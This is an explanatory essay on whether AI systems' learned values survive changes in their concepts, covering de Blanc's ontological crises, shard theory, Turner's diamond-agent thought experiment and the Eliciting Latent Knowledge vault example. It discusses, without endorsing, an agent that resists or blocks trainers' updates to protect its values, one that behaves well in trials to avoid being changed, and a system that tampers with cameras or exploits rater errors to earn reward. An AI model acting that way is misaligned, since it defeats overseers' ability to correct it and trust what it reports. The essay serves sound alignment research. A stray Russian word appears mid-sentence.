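# Whether learned values can keep up with new concepts when feedback can no longer judge behavior

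## How training is said to carry values through a change of concepts

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal loses its definite meaning because the agent's picture of the world no longer contains the concepts in which the goal was stated. Writers on AI safety have discussed such crises since at least 2011. They fear that a machine could come to understand the world much better than its builders did and, as a result, lose track of what they had asked it to do. One answer, the gradualist reply, is that modern AI systems acquire their values and their picture of the world together, in very small steps, so neither gets far ahead of the other. This reply depends on training to keep the two in step, but training works by scoring behavior, and the people or programs that do the scoring may lack the concepts the system has come to use.

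In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to represent the world, and a world model is the part that uses those concepts to predict what will happen. For example, a parent who thinks that children fall ill from getting chilled has an ontology that contains draughts, wet hair and chills, and a world model that predicts that a child who goes out with wet hair will fall ill. The parent's goal of keeping the children from getting chilled uses the same concepts. Then the parent learns about viruses and how they pass from hand to hand at nursery. Nothing in the new ontology corresponds to a chill in the old sense, so the goal, taken literally, no longer refers to anything. Almost any parent would easily adapt and start washing hands, because they cared about the child's health all along and still have that concept. It is less clear that a machine would adapt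 in the same way.

### A goal without its terms

The classic statement of the problem is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores how desirable each possible state of the world is. A programmer can write such a rule by hand only for an ontology they understand. But an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, so de Blanc wants to allow for agents that upgrade or replace theirs. After such a change, the rule may no longer apply to anything in the agent's ontology.

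His example is an agent taught classical physics that must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so this is in effect a goal about atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious how it should rate any given state. The agent cannot plan until this is resolved. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the same problem for agents that learn their models from experience. The designer specifies which objects matter, but the model the agent learns may contain no structure that matches the specification.

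De Blanc proposes translating states of the agent's new ontology, O₁, into states of its old ontology, O₀, which its utility function U can rate. A function φ maps each state of O₁ to the state of O₀ it most resembles, or to a mixture of several. The agent can then rate a new state s as U(φ(s)). To find φ, de Blanc uses a program that searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, under which each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible.

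He tried this on a toy case. An agent models a corridor as having four positions, its sensors register only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends to the ends and split the center position of the new corridor almost evenly between the two middle positions of the old one (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal was to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, which is surely what anyone would have wanted.

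The choice of goal made this easy, though. The sensors distinguish the right end from the other positions, so the two models match there. Had the goal been to stand one step from the left end, the same φ would have given full value to the second position and about half value to the third, even though the agent's sensors show the same thing in both. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it was not computationally tractable for large ontologies. In an online thread about the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader agreed that the problem was important but thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology involves so many unsolved philosophical questions. The method also needs both ontologies laid out as tables of states. Nobody has such a table for a large neural network,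 and finding what a human concept corresponds to inside one is a separate research problem, known as ontology identification.

### Training on a reward

De Blanc considered avoiding this problem by defining the agent's goal on its inputs, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible inputs stays the same however the agent's ontology changes. He rejected the idea because builders care about what happens in the world, any reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever issues the signal. Developers of today's systems use reward to shape the system during training, but they don't write "maximize reward" into the system as its goal.

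Training shapes a neural network, a web of simple units arranged in layers, by changing the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. In the usual procedure, gradient descent, the computer runs the network on some examples, measures how far the output falls short, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have helped, and moves every weight a little in the helpful direction. It repeats this a very large number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of a network that handles images might come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. No programmer puts those features there, so a network's ontology is also a product of training and changes as the weights do.

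General-purpose systems are trained in stages. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. A language model learns to predict text, and most of its world model forms at this stage. In post-training, developers refine the результат network, in part by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* describes the loop for language models. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer grades them, and the training program takes gradient steps based on the grades, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training depends on differences between grades, so if every answer the model might give earned the same grade, the updates would average out to no change.

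The grades used in training come from people or from automatic tests. The people, called raters, score a system's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Training requires far more graded answers than raters can read, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments and grade in their place. Because the reward model learns from those judgments, it has no independent access to what the raters missed. For mathematics and programming, developers can often use automatic checks instead, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Fatigue and flattery don't affect an automatic check, but it covers only what its author thought to check.

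The "values" of a network of this kind are whatever in it steers its choices. Using the term doesn't imply that the network has feelings, and values are not the same as the reward. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher whose version of the gradualist reply comes next, explained the difference between values and reward in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment. He said that developers trained GPT-4 to reduce its prediction errors, but that reducing them is not GPT-4's goal, unless perhaps someone prompts it in a very odd way.

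Pope sees people's values both in which plans they think of and in how they rank those plans. For example, people asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of a fire crew carrying her out, not of an explosion, though that would also get her out. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that much of what comes to mind is mere habit or convenience. Pope granted that the line between these and values is blurry, and said that people mostly draw it by asking which of their tendencies they and those around them endorse. For a network, "values" can be used broadly enough to include habits, since a habit that steers choices matters as much as a principle does.

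### Pope's case for gradual change

Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, the view that human values are many separate influences on decisions, each formed by rewarding events and active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as telling a joke or deciding to meet, and over time something like a friendship value forms.

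De Blanc's agent has one ontology, then another, and a single rule between them. Pope holds that neither people nor trained networks are like that. On his view, a learner has a distribution over possible ontologies and uses whichever seems to suit the occasion. When a student takes up quantum mechanics, the distribution spreads into a new region and keeps the old ones, rather than switching overnight from a classical world to a quantum one. This spreading goes on throughout learning, so existing values have already carried over through many small changes of concept and can usually carry over through the next. Pope thinks this explains why physics courses do not ruin people's morals. He also does not have to suppose that evolution built special machinery for such crises, which would be strange, since our ancestors never had to learn quantum mechanics.

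New values can form where existing ones give poor guidance. Someone deciding which charity to support may find that "don't steal" and "don't kill" do not help much, and adopt utilitarianism. But utilitarianism also has implications for stealing and killing. Pope describes moral philosophy as a kind of bargaining between values, in which the new value is accepted only once it no longer contradicts the old ones too badly on the questions they already cover.

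Pope's case that this carries over to machines rests on a similarity between brains and networks. Both, he told AXRP, get most of their abilities from predicting what comes next, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement on top to direct them. He conceded that humans receive reward throughout life, whereas developers have usually done the predictive training first and the reinforcement afterwards, though he pointed to experiments that mix human preferences into pre-training from the start. The difference matters for his reply because, if most of the world model is in place before the reward arrives, it has not developed alongside the reward in the way the human comparison suggests.

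The human evidence is also less clear than it looks. People who learn quantum mechanics may keep their values because they never translate them into the new ontology. They still think about tables and neighbors, and use the equations for certain problems. If so, they avoid the crisis, and their example tells us little about a mind that does start to plan in the new terms. Some people do go through something very like a crisis. A believer who loses faith in God can find that the aims that organized their life no longer make sense, and may have to rebuild them. Pope is right to limit the claim about people to "usually," but that leaves open what happens in the other cases.

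Pope's best evidence on mechanism comes from rats. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, even though all their experience of it had been bad. Pope follows the researcher Steve Byrnes in explaining this. The genome can't encode the concept of a sprayer, but it can encode a predictor for the taste of salt. As the rat learns about its surroundings, that predictor becomes attached to whatever in the rat's world model brings salt. A simple, fixed signal thus comes to point at a concept that played no part in the rat's evolution.

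The gradualist reply depends on this, but Pope himself says that the genome can point only to things with some correlate it can detect. A rat's tongue, for example, can detect salt. Likewise, training can attach a network's values to the right part of a new ontology only if the scoring distinguishes that part from the wrong one.

### Discriminating, silent and reversed feedback

Co-adaptation is the joint change of a system's values and world model under continued training. Training corrects the world model by comparing its predictions with data. A wrong prediction counts as an error even if no person has the concept that would have fixed it, so predictive training can give a system an ontology well beyond that of its raters. Values, however, are corrected only through a score, which depends on what a rater, a reward model or a test can detect.

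Suppose a system tends an orchard, and raters score its work from photographs of the fruit. The system has used soil measurements to form the concept of a fungus that keeps the roots healthy. The raters have never heard of this fungus. Good behavior is what the raters would choose if they understood everything the system was doing, which here means sparing the fungus.

If harming the fungus spoils this season's fruit, the damage is visible in the photographs, and the careful system scores higher than the careless one. This feedback is discriminating, meaning that good behavior scores higher than bad. The raters do not need to know why the fruit looks better or to be right every time, as long as good behavior scores higher on average. The gradualist reply is strong in this case, because training can attach the system's values to a concept its raters do not have.

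If the damage takes ten years to show, both treatments earn the same score. Under this silent feedback, training cannot favor the system that spares the fungus. The outcome then depends on how the system's existing values apply to the new concept. They may extend to it sensibly, as Pope expects they usually will. If they don't, further training of the same kind will not correct them, and weight changes made for other reasons may shift them in the meantime.

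A treatment that kills the fungus could also give glossier fruit for a few seasons. Bad behavior would then score higher than good behavior. Values and world model would still change together, as the gradualist reply says, but each round of training would make the system more inclined to kill the fungus.

The same raters can give all of these kinds of feedback at once, for different parts of what a system does. To find out which kind applies to a given behavior, one has to ask both what the system could represent and what the feedback could detect. A system with no concept of the fungus may still kill it, but only by accident, and learning more might fix that. If the system has the concept but its raters see only photographs, learning more will not change its score.

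## An agent trained to seek diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, worked out step by step how a machine's values might survive the growth of its world model. He describes an imaginary agent that comes to want diamonds while its thinking is still crude, and still wants them after it becomes far more intelligent than its builders. Nobody has run this training. Turner invented the details and expected many of them to be wrong, and he thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language models than from a robot like the one he described.

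Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. This lets him examine whether training can aim an agent at a chosen thing without having to decide what a good future looks like. By this standard, the training succeeds even if the agent kills everyone, as long as it then makes lots of diamonds. It does not have to make as many as possible. He thinks an agent devoted to maximizing a single quantity would be extremely hard to produce.

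### From a concept to a want

Developers first train a large network to predict several kinds of data until its world model includes the concept "diamond". They then teach it to control a robot body by imitating people in simulations. Both sets of data contain more about diamonds than usual, and some of the people it imitates walk toward diamonds because they want them. Turner needs this stage to give the agent a concept of diamond much like ours. He relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful.

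Next, the agent is trained with rewards. It sometimes approaches a nearby diamond, partly out of habits it picked up through imitation, and gets a reward when it does. Gradient descent then makes approaching more likely. Many changes inside the network would have this effect, but Turner expects the easiest to be one that uses the network's existing concept of a diamond to add a rule, roughly "if there is a diamond, go toward it." This rule is an influence on the agent's actions, not a stored sentence, and it grows stronger the more strongly the network registers a diamond nearby. Shard theory's term for such an influence is "shard."

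But an agent that had learned to go toward shiny objects would have earned the same rewards. The trainers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white object that is not a diamond, or some other small object, and penalize the agent for approaching any of these. Of the concepts the agent is likely to be using, only "diamond" then predicts which approaches are rewarded. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 such trials. He also suggests looking inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, and choosing the trials so that only the diamond feature predicts the reward.

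All this has to happen early, before the agent knows that it is in training. Until then, it cannot behave well just to score highly while wanting something else. It responds to objects more or less by reflex, and the rewards change those reflexes directly.

The trainers also do not have to define a diamond. A programmer writing the goal by hand, as in de Blanc's setting, would have to decide how pure the stone must be and which arrangements of carbon count. Turner's agent responds most strongly to typical diamonds and, once it can plan, steers toward futures that contain them.

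The agent then moves on to harder tasks, such as games of chess and real mazes, each ending with a diamond and a reward. Predictive training continues throughout, so the agent keeps forming new concepts, some of them perhaps very unlike ours. Turner thinks the rewards prevent this from causing an ontological crisis. When the agent solves a maze because it wants the diamond at the end, its diamond concept has helped to produce the reward, so the update strengthens the connection between that concept and the agent's choices. An "alien" concept could take over only by producing reward that the diamond concept doesn't already produce, and little such reward is left. Turner describes this effect by saying that the diamond concept "gradient starves" its rivals.

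### What the rewards must do

A short calculation shows how much this depends on the scores. Suppose the agent chooses among several objects. The network gives each option a a number z(a), and a standard formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), summing over all options b.

If choosing a earns a reward R(a), the agent can expect to earn on average

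R̄ = Σ π(b)R(b).

Training changes the numbers so as to raise this average. A small increase in z(a) raises the probability of a at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other option b at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying each change by the reward for that option and adding up gives the effect on the average:

π(a)(1 − π(a))R(a) − Σ π(a)π(b)R(b), summing over the options b other than a, = π(a) × (R(a) − R̄).

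This is the expected push on option a, which is positive only if a scores better than the agent's average. Suppose the agent chooses between a real diamond and a fake with equal probability.

| Feedback | Score for the real diamond | Score for the fake | Average score | Push toward the real diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 |
| Silent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
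| Reversed | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.05 |

The real diamond earns the same reward every time, so only the alternative's score determines whether training strengthens the agent's preference for diamonds, leaves it unchanged or erodes it. The diamond concept therefore has to earn more reward than competing concepts would, not just keep earning reward as it does in Turner's story.

The same formula explains starvation. With two options, the push toward the real diamond is p(1 − p) times the difference between the scores, where p is the probability of choosing the real one. If the real diamond scores 1 and the fake scores 0, the push falls from 0.25 when p is 50 percent to 0.09 at 90 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent. An agent that already chooses well therefore learns little more from the reward, which does little to strengthen a rival concept. If the fake scores 1.2 instead,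 the push points toward the fake but is still small when p is near 100 percent, so starvation slows the change without stopping it. In this simple model, with a step size of 0.1, an agent that starts by choosing the real diamond 90 percent of the time takes about 330 average updates to fall to 50 percent, and one that starts at 99 percent takes about 2,700. The numbers would be quite different in a real network, because its options share weights, but a strong early preference would still delay the change.

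In the early trials, the feedback can distinguish good behavior from bad because the trainers and the agent can both tell a diamond from a sapphire. The objections to Turner's story are mostly about cases where the trainers are wrong or have not thought of a difference that matters.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Turner's story allows for some mistakes. If a trainer accidentally rewards the agent near a wall, the update slightly strengthens a useless habit, such as turning around near walls. Random errors like this do limited harm. If one score in ten is wrong at random, real diamonds earn 0.9 on average and fakes earn 0.1, and the push toward real diamonds falls only from 0.25 to 0.2.

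John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, was more worried about mistakes that follow a pattern. In a reply to Turner, he called the story's reliance on correct labels a fatal flaw. Suppose the trainers show the agent 50 diamonds and 50 fakes, one at a time, and give it a point for approaching anything they take to be a diamond. Five of the fakes are set in gold rings, and the trainers mistake all five for diamonds. An agent that approaches only diamonds earns 50 points, while one that also approaches anything in a gold ring earns 55, so training will favor the rule that includes the trainers' mistake. The feedback is discriminating for most of the stones but reversed for those five, because it rewards the agent for approaching fakes.

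Pope doubted that a network would work out how its trainers assign labels. He pointed out that people do not usually end up pursuing activity in their own reward circuits, even neuroscientists who know about those circuits. Inferring a hidden process from a series of scores is very hard, and networks readily memorize exceptions instead. Turner added that the agent already has the concept of a diamond when the rewards begin but has never seen anyone label its behavior.

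Wentworth partly accepted this, but replied that the agent only has to pick up a simple regularity in the errors, such as the gold rings, and can do so without understanding the labeling. He mentioned a robot hand that had learned from human ratings to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. He also thought Turner had underestimated how complicated the intended rule is, because "bring the body I control closer to a diamond" takes several concepts even if "diamond" is a single concept for the agent.

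Pope expected a less stark result, in which the agent would learn many slightly different versions of "diamond," some of them skewed by the raters' tastes. It might prefer a cut and polished stone to a giant slab of pure diamond, for example, because people tend to think of diamonds as jewelry. Turner found the variety reassuring, since having more influences makes it more likely that some push the agent in the right direction. Wentworth did not see how having many versions would help if every one was imperfect, because conditions that make one fail are likely to make many fail. He seems to be right when the versions all come from the same raters. If the raters cannot spot a certain fake, every version learned from their scores may include it.

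Turner's better answer is that the rewards have to be good only in the situations the agent actually gets into. The formula supports this, because it weights each option's reward by the probability that the agent chooses it, so a mistaken score for something the agent never tries has no effect. Some other proposals for making AI safe need a grader that correctly scores every plan a very intelligent agent could think of, including plans designed to exploit the grader, which Turner considers hopeless. He granted that trainers might still have to be quite skillful in the situations the agent does encounter.

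Nobody can list those situations in advance, though, because the curriculum is meant to make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent goes to places and tries things that its trainers did not plan for. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of an agent that hides a diamond from the system that checks for one. Trainers who score sapphires and chairs perfectly may also be unprepared for an agent that learns to grow crystals.

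### Diamonds and what goes with them

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that the agent would come to want diamonds in the first place. He expected the rewards to produce many substitutes, such as a liking for glitter, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being near diamonds rather than for diamonds to exist. He also thought that rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds would produce only an unintelligent robot. Once the trainers added tasks that required thought, he expected the rewards to instill other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

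Turner replied that his curriculum does require thought, and that he would not mind if the agent also valued understanding the world. He asked why the substitutes would replace a desire for diamonds rather than form alongside it. He agreed that getting the right desire to form was one of his main worries, but thought fairly simple measures might be enough.

Soares and Turner also had different aims. People at MIRI originally posed the diamond problem as building an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, in the hope of learning how to direct any mind at a target. Soares thinks researchers would learn little about that from an agent that made some diamonds but spent most of its resources on other things. Turner was not trying to solve that problem and considers it a poor choice.

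Some of Soares's substitutes are easier to deal with than others. Trials with sapphires and other shiny objects penalize a liking for glitter. Nearness is harder, because a diamond exists whenever the agent is rewarded for being near one. An agent that wants to be near diamonds would therefore earn the same rewards as one that wants diamonds to exist, and the feedback can't distinguish between them. Wentworth expected the agent to want mainly to be near lots of diamonds, and perhaps never to consider making any. He proposed rewarding the agent for causing more diamond to exist instead of for approaching diamonds.

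Turner accepted that trainers could add making diamonds to the curriculum, but he expected the agent to start making them without that training. He noted that he likes the idea of Dyson swarms, vast collections of solar panels around a star, though nobody has ever rewarded him for making one. This is a reasonable point about people, but it concerns how an existing value extends to something new, and the scores do nothing to make the agent's values extend that way.

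### What keeps the concept attached

Trainers can design a task that rewards nearness over existence, or the reverse, because people can name the difference, but they cannot do this for a concept they lack. Suppose the agent comes to classify crystals by a property no person has noticed. One of its new classes contains every diamond and also a second material that none of the trainers' tests can distinguish from diamond. A pull toward this class would earn the same rewards as a pull toward diamonds. The trainers separated diamonds from sapphires by swapping one for the other, but they cannot deliberately swap in a material they do not know about. Turner's idea of inspecting the network's features might help, but researchers would first have to work out what the new feature stands for, which is the problem of ontology identification.

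The feedback in this case doesn't distinguish diamonds from the second material, so the agent can keep valuing diamonds only because it learned that concept first. If the second material also looks slightly more brilliant, and the trainers reward brilliance, the agent gets more reward for the second material than for diamonds.

Leon Lang, another participant in the discussion, questioned the claim that reward keeps the diamond concept in the network. He thought it would stay simply because it is useful for making predictions. To explain what else could go wrong, he wrote the agent's behavior as a sum of bids from its shards:

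f(o) = softmax(Σ aᵢ(o) × fᵢ(o)).

Here o is what the agent observes, fᵢ(o) lists how strongly shard i favors each action, and aᵢ(o) is how active that shard is in the current situation. The softmax turns the totals into probabilities, as before. Let shard 0 be the diamond shard, which at first is very active in almost every situation. When the agent faces a new kind of maze, training might change shard 0 so that it solves the maze. Or training might make shard 0 less active in mazes, so that a shard unrelated to diamonds takes over there. Lang thought this second change might be easier once the diamond shard had become complicated. If it happened often enough, the diamond shard could lose all its influence.

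Turner agreed that the diamond shard could lose influence in some ways, but did not find this one particularly plausible. He regarded it as a question of degree, and said that a fun new activity does not wipe out people's other important values.

Lang's distinction between having a concept and acting on it is useful whether or not the proposed mechanism is right. A person who gives up collecting stamps still knows what a stamp is. Prediction can keep "diamond" in the agent's ontology, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to pursue diamonds. Training in the mazes may not give it one either. If every maze has a diamond at the end, a shard that just heads for the end will collect all the rewards. Trainers could fix this by leaving some exits empty and putting diamonds in side passages, but again only because they can tell an exit from a diamond.

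How much a concept gains by being learned first is also uncertain. One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* suspected that early learning has a large effect on later learning in small networks but very little in very large ones. As a network grows, each update changes it less and the effects of many small updates come closer to adding up, so their order matters less. The commenter also questioned whether gradient descent mainly strengthens whichever shard is already succeeding. It might instead strengthen everything in the network that would have helped produce the right result.

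The problem had two possible solutions. Larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the importance of order, and successful parts of a network might take over the connections of unsuccessful parts before those could develop. Still, the commenter found it "too good to be true" that gradient descent would differ from ideal reasoning in exactly the ways alignment requires. Turner replied that this gave no reason why his story should fail, and that effective learning may well have such convenient properties, since some people seem to have them.

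If the commenter is right about large networks, the feedback in Turner's story must distinguish the diamond concept from its alien rival for longer. Training would strengthen both concepts as long as they earned the same rewards, and only a difference in reward could favor one of them. Turner agreed with another commenter that starvation might not work, and that the agent might keep moving toward more alien concepts until it wanted to stop.

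### When the agent protects its own values

Turner's story also relies on the agent wanting to keep valuing diamonds. What the agent sees next depends on what it does, so continued training in prediction pushes it to model itself. Turner compares this to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If he does not know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he will walk past the bag without eating any. In time the agent also learns how training changes it. It can then foresee that a certain plan would lead to updates that make it care less about diamonds. The agent rejects that plan because it presently values diamonds and the plan would lead to fewer of them.

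At first the agent can protect itself only by choosing what to do. In the two-option formula, the push is p(1 − p) times the difference in scores. If the agent never chooses the fake, p is 1 and the push is zero, however well the fake would have scored. An agent that can tell the two apart, and understands what the extra reward would do to it, can refuse the fake much as a person might refuse a first dose of heroin. Turner imagines that the agent could later keep backups of itself, test updates on a copy, and undo or block the harmful ones. Feedback would then need to distinguish real diamonds from fakes only until the agent could defend its values. After that, however, the agent itself would be preserving its values, whereas in Pope's version of the gradualist reply, training updates them along with the world model.

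This works only if the agent comes to want diamonds before it understands its training, and understands its training before reversed feedback has done much damage. If it understood its training before it wanted diamonds, it might protect some other want, and behave well in the trials only to prevent the trainers from changing it. Wentworth thought the damage would come before the understanding, because controlling one's own training is an advanced ability that earns little reward, whereas exploiting a simple pattern in the raters' errors is easy and is rewarded immediately.

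Another commenter expected the opposite order. An agent that is learning to predict its own behavior has to model its own shards, and it has probably encountered the idea of addiction in pre-training, so it could realize early that its values might change for the worse. It would have less reason to learn the details of how people assign labels. To protect its values, it would mostly need to keep pursuing diamonds. Turner agreed with Wentworth that controlling one's own training is an advanced ability, but thought that starvation could hold back the rival desire even without that ability.

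None of them had a measurement that could settle the question. In the simple model above, reversed feedback took about 330 updates to undo a 90 percent preference and 2,700 to undo a 99 percent one, so the outcome depends heavily on how strong the want is when the scores go wrong. Language models may also not learn things in the order Turner's argument requires. They can learn about rewards and gradient descent from their training text before they receive any reward, so their trainers cannot assume that they know as little about training as the agent in the early diamond trials.

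The defense works equally well for a mistaken value. An agent that had learned to want both diamonds and anything in a gold ring would protect that value too, and would resist feedback that distinguished the two and could correct it. Turner can accept this risk because the only goal in his story is diamonds, and the agent is allowed to take over the world to get them. People who wanted to keep correcting a system would have to treat its ability to protect its values as a danger.

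Soares doubted that even an agent that really wanted diamonds would still want them once it started to reflect on itself. Reflection brings out conflicts between values, and much can depend on how the agent resolves them. He observed that most people probably could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this might decide to care more about people out of sight, or to care less about people nearby. People do not always side with their stronger feeling, either. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only faintly uneasy about it, but decide on reflection that the unease was right.

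Turner replied that an agent that mainly wants diamonds would not knowingly adopt values that would lead to fewer of them. He found this argument quite strong, though he agreed that it needed much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. The argument does seem strong as long as the agent knows what "fewer diamonds" means.

But Turner's own list of open questions includes how to avoid "catastrophic ontological shift during jumps in reflectivity." He imagines an agent that has taken itself to be a robot and then discovers that it is a program running on many computers in a server farm. Suppose it wants to be near diamonds. It now has to decide whether the robot's body or the computers should be near them. It was rewarded only when the body was near a diamond, but it had never had to distinguish the body from itself, so its past rewards fit both readings. The agent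 can't choose between them just by wanting to protect its value, because it has to know what the value is before it can tell which changes would damage it.

This is de Blanc's problem again, and it arises just when the agent is supposed to take over from the feedback. Turner expected more thinking to resolve the question, but one commenter considered it one of the two hardest on his list. If the trainers saw the problem coming, they could reward only one of the two readings, as long as the agent had not yet started blocking their updates.

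## A vault guarded by a system that knows more than its raters

Turner's trainers could pick up a stone and check whether it was a diamond. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine raters who see the diamond only on camera. They are rating a system that has to protect it from thieves, and a video made to hide a theft can look exactly like a video of a safe diamond.

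The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that could stop even a very sophisticated robbery. No one knows how to operate all the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI uses a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible action sequence, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and a reward model learns from their ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the highest score from the reward model.

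People can follow a simple plan, such as locking a door when a thief approaches, but they can't follow one with thousands of coordinated steps, so they must judge it by the video alone. Such a plan might keep the thief out, but it might also swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show an old recording.

If all these plans led to equally reassuring videos, the feedback would not favor any of them. But it could easily favor the wrong plan, and the system picks whichever plan scores best. Suppose the best real defense keeps the diamond in place 95 times out of 100, while tampering with the camera produces a perfect picture 99 times out of 100. If a video scores 1 when it shows a diamond and 0 when it doesn't, the defense earns 0.95 on average and the tampering earns 0.99. The system will tamper with the camera, even though the raters described every video correctly.

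The owners could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. A capable enough planner might defeat any set of sensors, and the owners would have to keep improving theirs to stay ahead of their own security system.

Like the system in the orchard, the predictor can learn things that no rater understands, such as facts about electronics. The SmartVault plans by searching, whereas the gradualist reply is about values that training builds into a network. But Christiano and colleagues think almost the same problem arises for an agent that learns directly from rewards.

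### Asking the predictor

To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor has to account for the hacking. Its computation therefore contains information indicating that the camera no longer shows the room. This information is latent knowledge, which the predictor uses but does not output.

Christiano and colleagues propose to extract what the predictor knows with a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions in ordinary language. A rater could ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer was no, the rater would reject the plan, however good the video looked, without having to understand how the trick worked. In the orchard example, raters who had never heard of the fungus could ask whether the trees would still be healthy in ten years. An honest reporter would let feedback distinguish good behavior from bad again,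 without anyone having to learn the system's concepts.

The reporter only has to answer questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. It does not have to say whether an object assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues suspect that answering the clear questions may be enough for safety, because people who stay alive, healthy and free to learn can leave the harder ones for later.

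But the reporter also has to be trained on answers from people. The trainers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and have people answer questions about what happened. They would then hope that the reporter still answers honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can't tell whether it has tampered with anything. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first, but describe a way it could fail.

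### Two reporters with the same score

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, and it can be used to calculate the probability of any variable from the ones already observed. The human net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack." The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

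The direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. It finds the points where there is diamond, works out whether they are in the vault or in the pack, and answers accordingly. The human simulator is a reporter that ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It takes only the actions and the predicted video, and calculates what a person who saw them would conclude. In symbols:

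direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(a, v)

Here z is the predictor's internal state, a is the sequence of actions and v is the predicted video. T translates the state into human terms, and H imitates human reasoning. The table gives T's and H's answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter that the label favors |
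|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No | Neither |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake, and the person has doubts | None, because the trainers leave the case out | No | Not sure | Neither |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake, and the person notices nothing | Yes | No | Yes | Human simulator |

The direct translator doesn't score higher than the human simulator in any row, because a person labels each case with what they conclude from the video and the actions, which is exactly what the human simulator calculates. The two reporters tie when the person is right, but when the person is wrong, the feedback penalizes the honest answer.

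Trainers can do a lot to reduce the mistakes. For example, they could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and have an AI critic point out possible reasons for doubt. Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such measures, so they mostly assume that the labels contain no errors. Even then, the direct translator can at best do as well in training as the human simulator.

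### Better labels

An obvious improvement is to label some cases that would fool an ordinary observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick a colleague watching the video, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels it unsafe, so training now penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer but not the direct translator.

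The reporter could avoid the penalty by simulating a person who checks all one hundred weaknesses, because it would then agree with the operator on every training example. It would still give wrong answers if the SmartVault exploited something humans don't understand, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

People could learn more about transistors with help from AI assistants, and perhaps from debates between them. Christiano and colleagues doubt that people could keep up even if the assistants were perfectly honest. Gradient descent may find a useful pattern with less compute than any research would need to explain it. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. This matters to them because they want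 a method that adds little to the compute needed to train the unsafe system.

People might also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to people's current model that would most improve their predictions. People would then use the new model to label the videos. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber." Someone using it could predict the whole video and still not be able to tell whether the diamond was there.

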